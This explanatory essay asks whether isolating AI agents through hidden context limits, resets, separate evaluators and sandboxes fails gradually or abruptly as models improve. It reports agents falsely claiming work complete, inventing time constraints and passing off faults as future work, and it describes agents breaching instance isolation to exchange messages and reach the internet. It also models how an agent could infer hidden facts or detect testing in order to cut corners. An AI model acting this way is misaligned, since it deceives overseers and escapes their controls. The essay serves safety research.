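# Does isolating AI agents fail gradually or suddenly as they grow more capable?

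## What does isolating an AI agent mean, and what would count as gradual or abrupt failure?

Isolating an AI agent means withholding something from it, such as information, contact with other agents or access to outside systems, to make it less likely to behave in ways its developers do not want. The software company Cognition described a small case in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Its coding agent, Devin, took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated that it was running out of room for text, even with plenty left. Cognition's engineers switched on a version with room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) but capped its use at 200,000. The model went back to working normally without being retrained.

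The fix depends on the model believing that the advertised limit is the real one. A more capable successor with the same habit might work out that it isn't. Developers would like to know whether such fixes fail gradually over several generations of models, which would leave time to replace them, or almost all at once within a single generation. The question needs definitions first, because people use "isolation" for at least three different arrangements, and whether a failure counts as sudden depends on how fast the developer can react.

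### The model and the software around it

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, passing it a prompt, carrying out the action its output calls for and feeding back the result. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines an agent in roughly this way, as a system built on a language model that selects and executes actions through a surrounding layer of software. This layer is called the scaffold or harness. Some engineers use "scaffold" for what they assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes it, but the distinction is not always clear in practice. The scaffold determines which text the model sees, which tools it has and when it stops. It does not include the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

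A developer can change an agent's performance a good deal by changing only the scaffold. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 50 tasks from the SWE-Bench Mobile benchmark, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding scaffold and 12% in another. The scaffold was also the natural place for Cognition to intervene, since Anthropic trains the model.

A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, and its context window is the maximum size of that text. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that separates the context from the full record of a run. A session log stores everything that has happened, and the scaffold loads selected parts of the log into the window. Developers who build agents this way have a fuller record than the agent receives, and they choose what to leave out.

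### Drives that come from training

A learned misaligned drive is a pattern of behaviour, acquired in training, that turns up across many tasks and works against what the model's developers want. Calling it a "drive" does not imply that the model wants anything in the way a person does.

The clearest everyday example is apparent-success-seeking, or trying to look successful even when that makes actual success less likely. The term comes from *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research. An agent with this drive skips the awkward part of a job, reports the job as done and plays down whatever went wrong.

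The essay offers reinforcement learning as a best guess at the cause. This stage of training scores a model's attempts and strengthens whatever scored well. When a result is hard to check, a grader may give the same score to a finished job and to one that only looks finished. The model then loses nothing in its score by leaving out the hardest part without saying so. It may even score higher if training also penalises length or cuts off attempts that overrun the context window. The author suspects that the result is a collection of habits with no single goal behind them, and acknowledges that some of the behaviour may be lack of skill. The distinction affects how long a workaround will be needed, because a lack of skill should shrink as models improve, but a habit that training rewards may not.

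Early stopping fits this description and, unlike most overselling, has a recognisable trigger. The model stops when it estimates that its context window is nearly full, a pattern that engineers at Anthropic call "context anxiety". A developer can hide a trigger from the model, but it is much less clear what to hide from an agent that exaggerates its results whenever the work is hard to check, since that difficulty is part of the task itself.

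### Three things called isolation

Context isolation gives an agent only part of the task or its history, so that the cue for an unwanted behaviour is missing. Engineers mostly use the term for the same technique when the aim is to keep the main conversation uncluttered. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes the subagent, a helper with its own context window and instructions and a restricted set of tools, whose intermediate work stays out of the main conversation. *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes the same step as a switch to a clean context.

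A reset does something similar over time, with the developer clearing the context window and starting a new agent with a handoff note about the state of the work. Compaction, which is more common, summarises the earlier conversation in place so that the same agent can carry on. Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the agent did not start fresh and could still stop early.

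Context isolation withholds information from an agent, but the agent may recover it in several ways. It may infer the larger purpose of a task from the part it is given, which is called goal inference. It may also find the missing information in a file, possibly one it wrote itself. Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 write summaries to disk without prompting, and clearing the context window does not by itself clear the disk. The input passed to a subagent can also contain clues. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a subagent cannot see the main context, so it needs enough input to do its share, and relevant information ends up repeated across windows. Hiding more from a subagent therefore leaves it less informed about its work.

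Instance isolation keeps copies of a model from communicating with one another, so that they can't work together. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings, though it lets them delegate work and talk for some tasks (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). This isolation typically fails through a channel that nobody planned, such as a storage service that many copies can write to. Once a channel exists, one copy's discovery is available to all of them. This happened in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 supposedly separate agents, by the count of the AI evaluation group METR (2026), found a way to exchange messages.

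A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. OpenAI describes its own sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that run any action the model takes, in some tasks without internet access. A sandbox fails when an action takes effect outside it. Damage inside the sandbox is not a sandbox failure, which is why Gertler and colleagues separate the sandbox from the permission rules. An agent that deletes the wrong files in its own workspace has exceeded its permissions, but the sandbox has still held. Approval rules also cannot contain a process that has already left the sandbox.

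In all of these arrangements, a breach is any case in which an agent obtains or acts on what the developers meant to withhold. A breach need not do harm, since an agent could discover the true size of its window and still finish the job. The barriers can never be complete while the agent has work to do, because a subagent needs instructions, cooperating copies need a way to divide their tasks, and a programmer's sandbox usually needs some route for installing software. Gertler and colleagues state that tighter sandboxing limits what an agent can affect but also cuts it off from the environment it needs.

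None of the three changes the drive. The model's weights stay the same, and only its circumstances differ. Those circumstances can still have a large effect on behaviour. In an evaluation it built after the July incident, OpenAI found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and instructions of the company's public product. That is the developer's own figure for one evaluation, and the change involved more than isolation. Presumably, behaviour can also get worse if the protective circumstances go away.

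A drive that developers leave in place may also change. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses related motivations, in which a model pursues whatever made it score well in training. It warns that these motivations are unstable and could become more coordinated and longer-term during deployment, through shared context or channels between copies. If that is right, instance isolation must stop one copy's bad habits from spreading to the rest, as well as prevent teamwork. A developer who tested the drive when the agent first went into use would then have outdated information about what the isolation was containing.

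### Gradual and abrupt depend on who is responding

Engineers at Anthropic describe the way models lose accuracy over long inputs as "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff". For isolation, the distinction depends on how quickly developers can respond as well as on the shape of the curve of breach rates. Failure is gradual if the breach rate rises slowly enough for developers to notice and respond before breaches are common, and abrupt if it goes from rare to common faster than that.

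Suppose a team first notices breaches when they occur in 1% of runs, and considers them common at 20%. The odds of a breach (runs with one divided by runs without) then double every month, giving monthly readings of 1%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and 39%. A team that can put a repair in place within a week finishes while the rate is still about 1.2%, so the failure is gradual for that team. A team that needs six months finishes at 39%, more than a month after the rate passed its 20% threshold. For this slower team the failure is abrupt, even though the rate rose along the same curve, without any jumps.

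The 20% threshold is a choice, and it should depend on how much damage a failure does. A developer may tolerate an agent that stops early in one run out of five. But if a breach means that an agent has entered another company's computers, even one may be too many, and there is then little or no time between noticing the problem and being harmed by it. Degradation is therefore gradual in a useful sense only if the early breaches do little damage.

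Response time includes more than the repair, because someone also has to see the breach, understand what it means and have the authority to act. OpenAI says that one of its internal teams saw agents posting messages and getting disallowed internet access in late May 2026, but the company didn't begin stopping the evaluation runs concerned until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could go on. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shortens the time to a halt, but getting back to work safely takes longer. On 26 August, more than five weeks after the runs began to stop, OpenAI reported that some research workloads were slowly resuming and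 others still needed upgrades. The response time is therefore 30 minutes only for a company that can leave its agents switched off, and closer to the longer figure for one that depends on them.

Whether failure looks gradual or abrupt also depends on whether the breach rate is plotted against capability or time. Researchers who want to know how isolation and intelligence interact will plot it against capability, for instance the length of task that a model can complete. Developers see the rate change over time, and the capability of their agents jumps when they adopt a new model. Suppose the rate climbs evenly from 1% to 39% over some range of capability, and one release covers the whole range. Developers would see the rate jump on the day they upgraded, without observing any of the values in between. Conversely, a steep threshold in capability would give plenty of warning if progress towards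 it were slow and developers tested along the way.

Failure can also be measured across a fleet, meaning all the copies of a model that are running at the same time. With 1,200 independent copies and a breach rate of one in 10,000 per run, the chance of at least one breach is about 11%. At one in 1,000, it is about 70%. Both rates would look negligible to someone testing a few dozen runs, but the increase takes the fleet from probably intact to probably breached. These figures also assume that breaches don't spread. If the first copy to get through can share its method with the others, most of the fleet may follow within days, even if no single agent becomes more capable. A report that isolation "fails 0.1% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many copies run together and whether they share anything.

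What a developer has to do beforehand depends on whether isolation fails gradually or abruptly. If it fails gradually, the developer can reasonably rely on successive repairs, testing the isolation whenever a new model arrives, patching any leaks, and using the interval to train the drive out. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) already recommends re-testing a scaffold's assumptions about what a model cannot do at each step change in capability, though mainly to improve performance. If isolation fails abruptly, repairs come too late. The developer then needs either a safety margin (retiring the barrier, or giving the agent less to damage, while breaches are still close to zero) or a different kind of fix already in place. *Scaling Managed Agents* contains a small example of such a fix. Anthropic's engineers kept access credentials out of reach of the sandbox where the model's code runs.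 They could have limited what an agent might do with a credential instead, but they recognised that such a limit rests on a guess about what the model cannot do with it.

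## How do developers use isolation against unwanted drives today, and does it work?

Developers mostly use isolation to curb early stopping and overselling by controlling what an agent sees, including how full its context window appears to be. The public evidence is a few engineering posts, vendor guides and one user's detailed essay. Nearly all of it is about Anthropic's Claude models, and none of it is a controlled experiment. With the models of 2025 and early 2026, hiding or removing the cue for a bad habit seems to have worked better than telling the model to resist the habit.

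### Hiding the size of the window

Before Cognition's engineers tried concealment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they prompted the model quite aggressively to keep working. They found that reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough, so they added more at the end.

Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that kept track of its own context window. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* presents this ability as a feature because it lets a model plan its work and save its progress in time. In Cognition's coding agent, Devin, it also had side effects. As the window filled, the model wrote more summaries, ran fewer operations in parallel and settled more quickly on a fix that would close the task. It sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. Its estimates of the remaining room were very precise but consistently too low, so it could start to wrap up with plenty of space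 left.

The early stopping therefore depended on the model's estimate of its available context, which Cognition could change without changing the actual amount. The standard window at the time held 200,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. Capping the million-token version at that figure gave Devin the same usable context as before and raised only the advertised limit.

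This is a clean example of withholding a fact to curb a drive, because the model's apparent belief changed while its weights and usable context stayed the same. It is also an unusually easy one. A programmer doesn't need to know the true size of the context window to fix a bug, so hiding it did not make the agent worse at its job. Hiding the purpose of a task would be much more likely to hurt the agent's work.

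Cognition did not publish a count of early stops before and after the change, and its engineers inferred what the model "believed" from its behaviour. The company's headline figures, a doubling of speed and a 12% gain on its own evaluations, apply to the whole rebuild of Devin. If the scaffold summarises the history at 200,000 tokens, an agent could also notice this and infer that the advertised million is not the real limit, though Cognition did not report that Sonnet 4.5 ever did so.

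### Starting again with an empty window

Anthropic's engineers saw the same habit while building agents that write whole applications over several hours. Compaction, which summarises the history to free up room, did not stop it. It should have if the model was reacting only to how much room it had left. Perhaps the summary still showed that the agent was deep into a long job, and the model was also reacting to the job's length.

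Lack of skill may also have contributed. On BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of how much compaction Anthropic allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the gains to later models being better at choosing what to remember. An agent that loses important details whenever it summarises its history will do worse on long tasks even if it has no tendency to stop early.

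The engineers solved this with a full reset between sessions. An initial agent turned the specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent took one feature at a time and left handoff files for the next agent. Anthropic now suggests that each new agent also review the code's change history and run a basic test before adding anything.

Unlike Cognition's trick, a reset gives the new agent a window that really is empty, so even a more capable model that measured its remaining room perfectly would find nothing to contradict what it had been told. The reset can hide only how much work came before, and the handoff files have to reveal much of that.

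The drawback is that any information missing from the files is lost to the next agent. When Cognition relied on Sonnet 4.5's own notes, they sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. Anthropic adds that resets slow each run, use more tokens and complicate the software that coordinates the agents.

### A separate agent to judge the work

Resets did not address overselling. When asked to grade their own work, Anthropic's agents praised it even when a human could see it was mediocre. There was no single number to hide this time, so the engineer in charge split the job between a generator, which built the application, and an evaluator, which tested it. The generator still tended to praise its own work, but its opinion no longer decided whether the work was finished.

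Splitting the roles was not enough. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments they disagreed with, and rewrote the prompt over several rounds. Still, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of itself.

Before each stretch of work, the two agents agreed in writing on what "done" meant. One agreement contained 27 criteria. Afterward, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and sent the work back if it fell below any of several thresholds.

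Anthropic compared the full arrangement with a single agent on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games, using Opus 4.5 for both. The full arrangement cost over 20 times as much, but its program produced a playable game. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The difference can't be attributed to the evaluator alone, because a third agent, the planner, had also expanded the request into a specification with 16 features.

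A later run, in which Opus 4.6 built a music-production program, took about four hours and cost $124. The record button looked finished because it switched on and off, but the evaluator found that it didn't capture any sound from the microphone.

Similar checks are now standard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer can set a goal that a separate evaluator checks after every turn, or use a "stop hook", a script that keeps the agent from ending its turn until a test passes. By default, Claude Code ends the turn anyway after the script blocks it eight times in a row.

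### Harder tasks and misleading write-ups

Ryan Greenblatt tried many of the same measures on harder work and described the results in the April 2026 Redwood Research essay that introduced the term "apparent-success-seeking". The essay describes one expert user's experience with unusually hard tasks, many of which are difficult to check and run for a long time without supervision. He says this probably makes the problems more common and more visible than in ordinary use. He gives few counts, so the essay is better evidence of how these measures can fail than of how often they do.

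Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and test some further ideas. He told it to work autonomously and thoroughly, but it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. He then wrote standing instructions that warned the model about its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored them.

Next Greenblatt required the agent to go through an exit checklist, which included a review by a second agent. When the reviewer pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 cited time constraints that did not exist. He then added a stop hook that let the agent finish only after it declared the checklist complete, but the agent sometimes did so falsely. It also recorded faults as "future work" when it should have fixed them.

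Some of his repairs were a form of context isolation. The agents treated any suggestion of hurry as a reason to stop, so he came to think it important to avoid one. They treated budgets the same way, so he suggests setting them higher than a user would otherwise want, which resembles Cognition's trick with a different number. It also helped to have a planning agent split the job into smaller tasks and issue a new task for anything missing, or to give the remaining work to a new agent with an empty context window. Presumably a small task gives the habit fewer chances to appear, because the agent finishes before its window fills and has fewer awkward parts to skip.

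Greenblatt found that the model usually admitted to unfinished work as soon as he asked whether it had completed the full instructions. The information was evidently available, although he notes that it may not have been salient to the model when it stopped.

The reviewers' main weakness was their reliance on the worker's write-up. A reviewer has its own context window, but its view of the work is no longer independent once it reads the worker's description. On fairly straightforward tasks, reviewers did reasonably well when Greenblatt told them to distrust existing descriptions. On other tasks, they believed from the write-up that the worker had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had asked them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When a worker launched its own reviewer, the worker's instructions sometimes made the review much more lenient. The reviewers'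 scores could be a poor measure of progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

Greenblatt's final setup mostly fixed the early stopping, but it was slower and produced several kinds of bloat. He estimates that measures tailored to a specific problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of a related one, and that even this required human judgment. A thorough checklist did more harm than good with Opus 4.6 because the model spent too long on the steps, but without one it still skipped parts of the task. He settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks outside the agent.

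### Later models did not all improve in the same way

Anthropic reported in *Scaling Managed Agents* that early stopping "was gone" when its engineers used the same harness with Opus 4.5, and that the resets had become "dead weight". The engineer who built the evaluator wrote, slightly more cautiously, that Opus 4.5 had "largely removed" the behaviour. The engineer dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. Opus 4.6 also did not need the work divided into small pieces, and the builder agent ran coherently for more than two hours.

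This conflicts with Greenblatt's experience. He often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before it ran out of context, and suspected it was driven to consider the task done before compaction began. The tasks may explain the difference. Anthropic's agents had a detailed specification, and an evaluator sent incomplete work back to them, which could have corrected some early stopping before anyone counted it. Greenblatt's specifications were vaguer and his results harder to check. I therefore read "gone" as a claim about Anthropic's harness and tasks, not about Opus 4.5 in general.

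Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, but he attributes most of the improvement to its larger context window. The problem now tended to start at roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens out of a million. If he is right, a developer whose jobs all end before 400,000 tokens would think the problem was fixed, although much of the underlying tendency remained.

The more capable Fable 5 also shows a milder form of the habit. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the model can occasionally suggest a new session, offer to hand off the work or cut it short. The most common trigger is a visible countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count where possible, another use of concealment, or else to assure the model that it has plenty of tokens left.

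Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers a prompt telling that model not to stop because the context or session is long. By contrast, *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a model that completes full tasks without leaving placeholders. It recommends deleting old instructions that tell the model to check its work and removing separate verification steps from the scaffold, because both cause wasteful double-checking. For Fable 5, Anthropic still recommends separate verifiers with fresh context. The need for a workaround varies between models of the same generation and has not simply declined from one release to the next.

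Instructions may also have become more effective. By October 2025, when its guidance covered Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had published a prompt telling models not to stop early over token budgets. For Fable 5, Anthropic reports that telling the model to check each progress claim against actual results nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. This is the developer's own finding, without published rates, but it suggests Greenblatt's trouble with instructions may not carry over to later models.

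Cognition's research head, Silas Alberti, is also enthusiastic. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he describes Fable 5 working for eight hours overnight, when earlier models stayed on task for an hour at most. This is a promotional customer story, and it leaves open whether Devin still hides a token cap from its model. Cognition has less reason to hide one now, since Anthropic lists context windows of a million tokens for most of its recent models.

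### Unnecessary or ineffective?

A workaround can stop making a difference either because the model no longer has the drive or because it still has the drive but has seen through the workaround. A developer should delete the workaround in the first case and replace it in the second. In both cases, though, the workaround looks like outdated scaffolding, because removing it changes nothing.

The engineer who simplified Anthropic's harness removed one component at a time and reviewed the effect on the result. This is a good way to find parts that no longer matter, but it doesn't show why. The same limit applies to a larger cut. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions) for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.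 This shows that the models didn't need the text to do as well on those evaluations, but it is little evidence about a habit that appears only in sessions longer than the evaluations.

The failure rate could in principle distinguish an unnecessary workaround, which would leave few failures, from an ineffective one, which would leave many. But failures are hard to count because unfinished work that looks finished is easy to miss, and an evaluator elsewhere in the scaffold may repair it unnoticed. Some failures may also come from lack of skill.

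A better test of Cognition's trick would give the same tasks to the same model under three conditions. In the first, the model has a million tokens. In the second, it has 200,000 but the scaffold reports a million. In the third, it has 200,000 and the scaffold reports that limit accurately. The tasks should take the agent close to 200,000 tokens without needing more, so that running out of tokens can't explain an unfinished task. Someone who has not read the agent's write-up should count the unfinished tasks at the first submission, before any evaluator sends work back.

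| State of the workaround | Real million tokens | Advertised million, hidden cap | Open limit of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still working | Few early stops | Few early stops | Many early stops |
| Unnecessary | Few early stops | Few early stops | Few early stops |
| Ineffective | Few early stops | Many early stops | Many early stops |

Removing the workaround can't show whether it was unnecessary or ineffective, because that test compares only the last two columns, which match in both cases. The column with a real million tokens provides the baseline. If early stops are common there too, the main cause is lack of skill or some other cue rather than the size of the window. Developers could also ask the model how much room it has left. An estimate that follows the hidden cap would be an early sign that the model has detected the cap. Such answers need calibrating first, though, because Sonnet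 4.5 consistently underestimates the room it has left.

The test would be expensive. To distinguish a 5% rate of early stopping from a 15% rate with conventional statistical confidence, a developer needs about 140 runs per condition. If each run cost $124, as Anthropic's music program did, the three conditions would cost about $52,000. Shorter tasks cost less but may never trigger the habit. This may partly explain why the published accounts rely so heavily on engineers' impressions.

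By this standard, Anthropic's resets were probably unnecessary for Opus 4.5 on its own tasks, because the agents kept working after the engineer brought back the long sessions that had triggered the habit. This evidence is incomplete because the evaluator was still running. Greenblatt's instructions and checklists were partly ineffective from the start, but they hid nothing that a model could discover. None of these accounts describes a model that discovered that a limit was false and went back to stopping early.

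Even the three-way test can give the wrong answer if the model detects that it is being tested. It might then finish its work under all three conditions, so the results would be the same whether the workaround was ineffective or unnecessary.

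## Can an agent work out what has been hidden from it?

An agent can get past isolation by inferring the hidden fact from what it can see or by finding it elsewhere. Cognition's false token limit could fail either way, if the agent noticed how early its scaffold summarised the history or read the true setting in a file. Developers can restrict access to the file and try to cut off messages from other agents. Inference is harder to block because the evidence is in material they chose to show the agent.

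Besides the purpose of its task (goal inference), an agent may work out facts about its own situation. Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. Evaluation awareness is the part about whether someone is testing the model.

### How small clues add up

Consider an agent that has learned to make poor work look good. Suppose this pays only when an automatic checker is the sole judge of the output, because a human reader would notice. The developers don't tell the agent who will judge. It starts with odds of 1:9 that the checker is alone, a probability of 10%. ("Belief" is shorthand here for whatever inside the model makes it behave as if those were the odds.)

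Under Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds that the checker is alone by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often the clue appears when the checker is alone than when a person also reads the work. If requests for machine-readable output are twice as common when the checker is alone, one such request doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 2/(2+9), or 18%. After *n* independent clues of this strength, the odds are 2ⁿ:9.

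| Clues noticed | Odds that the checker is alone | Belief | Behaviour if the agent acts above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:9 | 10% | Honest work |
| 1 | 2:9 | 18% | Honest work |
| 2 | 4:9 | 31% | Honest work |
| 3 | 8:9 | 47% | Honest work |
| 4 | 16:9 | 64% | Honest work |
| 5 | 32:9 | 78% | Honest work |
| 6 | 64:9 | 88% | Poor work made to look good |

An 80% threshold would make sense for an agent that loses four times as much if a person catches it as it gains if nobody does. The agent's belief rises by 8 to 17 points with each clue, but its behaviour stays the same through the first five clues and switches at the sixth. If the instructions stay the same and each new model picks up one more clue than the last, a developer who tests only behaviour would see honest work from one model after another, with no sign that the next would behave differently.

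Real agents would probably switch less abruptly, since they won't notice the same clues on every run. Suppose ten clues are available and the agent acts once it has noticed six. If it has a 30% chance of noticing each one, it acts in about 5% of runs. At 50% it acts in 38% of runs, and at 70% in 85%. The rate still rises steeply, but a developer who counts breaches at the 5% stage gets a warning, which they wouldn't in the case shown in the table above.

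The multiplication also assumes that the clues are independent. A machine-readable format and the lack of a recipient's name may both come from one template, so the second clue would add little to the first. Developers can also weaken a clue on purpose. If they ask for machine-readable output in every task, no matter who reads it, the agent can no longer use that request to distinguish the two cases.

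### A limit that capability cannot move

If everything the agent sees is equally likely whether or not a person will read the work, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's belief stays at 10%, however capable it is. A more general result from information theory, the data processing inequality, implies that processing a text cannot yield more information about a hidden fact than the text contains.

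A lottery would come close to this limit. Suppose the developers draw lots after each submission, sending one job in ten to the checker alone and the rest to a person as well. Even an agent that knows exactly how the lottery works can only put a 10% chance on its own job going to the checker alone. A far more capable successor could do no better, as long as the draw is random and nothing about the result reaches the agent.

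However, the visible material has to be uninformative given everything the model already knows, and models keep learning about the world in training. A successor model whose training data described how a team works may infer from the team's name in the instructions that nobody there reads the output, even if the name meant nothing to the earlier model. A developer could therefore lose the independence by changing models, even with the same prompt. The limit also does not protect against an agent that would misbehave at 10% anyway.

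In most useful work, an agent's instructions are far from independent of the hidden fact, because that fact affects what good work looks like. Suppose a subagent writes medical summaries, half for doctors and half for patients, and the two audiences need different texts. With no evidence about the audience, it will write the right kind half the time. If it writes the right kind 90% of the time, anyone could guess the audience from its summaries 90% of the time, so its instructions must contain at least that much evidence. Cognition's token cap was an exception because it had no bearing on the work.

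A developer can split a job into tasks so small, such as sorting a list, that each reveals almost nothing about the job's purpose. But someone has to plan the tasks and fit the results together. If another agent does this, it can see the purpose.

An agent may also do useful work without identifying its purpose. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of a scene that suggests putting a book on a shelf when the user wants it on the desk. The surroundings make an action predictable without showing that it serves the user's goal, and the paper reports that current models can choose concrete actions from such context. This is somewhat reassuring for isolation, because an agent that follows the obvious next step has less need to ask what the step is for. But the agent may also assume that a task has its usual purpose when the real one is unusual, and a wrong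 guess could trigger a bad habit just as well as a correct one.

### What a model brings from training

Clearing an agent's context window removes everything it learned during the job but not what it learned in training. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 tested how well models could combine facts from training when the prompt barely hinted at them, an ability called out-of-context reasoning.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast situational awareness in *Taken out of context*. They call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that all of this applies to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an actor who has amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that an actor needs daily medicine, but does nothing until it occurs to him that he might be that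 actor.

"Taken out of context: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs" describes a test of one building block of the ability to work out hidden information, which is using facts from training that are not in the prompt. The researchers trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German, but included no examples of German answers. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, with no description in the prompt and no chance to write out its reasoning first. When the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot, GPT-3 scored at most 6%, which the researchers considered indistinguishable from the 2% it scored without this training. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the largest GPT-3 model reached 17%.

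A harder version required two facts from separate documents. The prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to recall that the company made Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best score was 9%. Accuracy rose with model size in both versions. These are low scores from old models, but the experiment showed that a model could act on a fact that was not in the prompt.

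The team also tested conflicting sources. Two fictitious news outlets described each chatbot differently, and the training data showed which outlet tended to be right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description for 92% of the chatbots for which the training data did not show which outlet was right. The model only had to recall a description, not act on it. Still, a developer who plants false statements in the training data to protect a secret should expect the model to learn which sources to discount.

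In that work, somebody had written each fact down. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) removed the fact and left only indirect evidence of it. One experiment trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place labelled only with a number, such as City 50337. No single document identified the place, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. After training on about 5,000 distances for each of five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average, again without writing out any reasoning.

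Another of their five tasks required combining many weak clues, as in the Bayes example. The model trained on individual coin flips and had to learn each coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' answers were not very accurate, but their probabilities tended to favor the correct bias. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

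GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks Treutlein and colleagues ran on both, though the two models may differ in more than size. Performance was unreliable on complicated patterns. The researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to work out hidden information in situations that mattered for safety, which would need much more complex reasoning.

They also put the training examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt, up to 200 at a time, and it did worse on every task than when it was trained on them. The comparison favors training, because they designed the tasks to show learning from training data, allowed far fewer examples in the prompt, and did not let the model reason in writing. But the result suggests that inference from training data and inference within a task are separate abilities, and that a developer can't judge one by measuring the other.

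The two kinds of inference also call for different precautions. Inference from training data happens before the agent starts work, and its results stay in the weights through every reset. Inference within a task uses evidence in the context window, which a developer can inspect, edit or clear. In terms of Bayes' rule, training sets the starting odds and how much weight each clue gets, while the task supplies the clues. For example, a later model that had learned from Cognition's published account of its token cap might start out more suspicious that an advertised limit is false, and then need fewer clues during the task to become convinced.

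### Working it out during the task

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied a pure case of inference within a task. They placed unrelated words on a grid or line and showed a model long sequences made by stepping from one word to a neighbour. They didn't give the model the layout, so it had to infer it from which words tended to appear next to each other.

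In four open-weight models, whose weights are public, the internal representations of the words came to resemble the hidden layout more closely as the sequence grew longer. The models could usually continue the sequence with a valid next word. When the same sequence came in a user's message and the model had to answer in a separate turn, accuracy dropped, although the representations matched the layout just as well.

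The next task was to apply a rule to the map. For example, the prompt might pair each word with the word two steps below it, and the model had to do the same for a new word. On the smaller grid, the open models managed about 40%. Some of them scored above 75% when the researchers spelled out the coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The models had something like a map but mostly failed to use it.

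Lepori and colleagues then tried models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. The team examined two Gemini models further, and both solved the problem almost perfectly once the prompt described the grid. When asked only to describe the structure behind a sequence, they often recognised a grid, but not always.

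This is evidence that inference within a task was still patchy in the strong models of 2025. It is weaker evidence about isolation, because models can't use their knowledge of the world to solve the puzzle. An agent looking at part of a software project can use file names, comments and conventions, and it has seen countless similar projects in training. Inferring the goal there might be much easier than finding an arbitrary grid.

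In none of these experiments did researchers give an agent one piece of a realistic project and ask what the project was for. A direct test could use pairs of projects that share an identical subtask and add clues to the instructions one at a time. Researchers would ask some copies of the agent to guess the project and check whether other copies changed their behaviour. If the agent guessed better than chance with no clues, the subtasks were not identical. The more interesting comparison would be between successive models given the same clues.

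### Does awareness of testing grow with scale?

Evaluation awareness is easier to study, because researchers can collect prompts from tests and from ordinary use and see whether a model tells them apart. Much of this work uses linear probes, which rely on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. To build a probe, researchers give the model pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use, and average the activations for each kind. The difference between the averages defines a direction. They then measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along that direction.

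A probe is usually scored by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They plotted the distance of each model's best probe score from 0.5 against the model's size. They reported that the points followed a power law, in which multiplying the size by a fixed factor multiplies that distance by another fixed factor. They concluded that developers could forecast the awareness of larger models.

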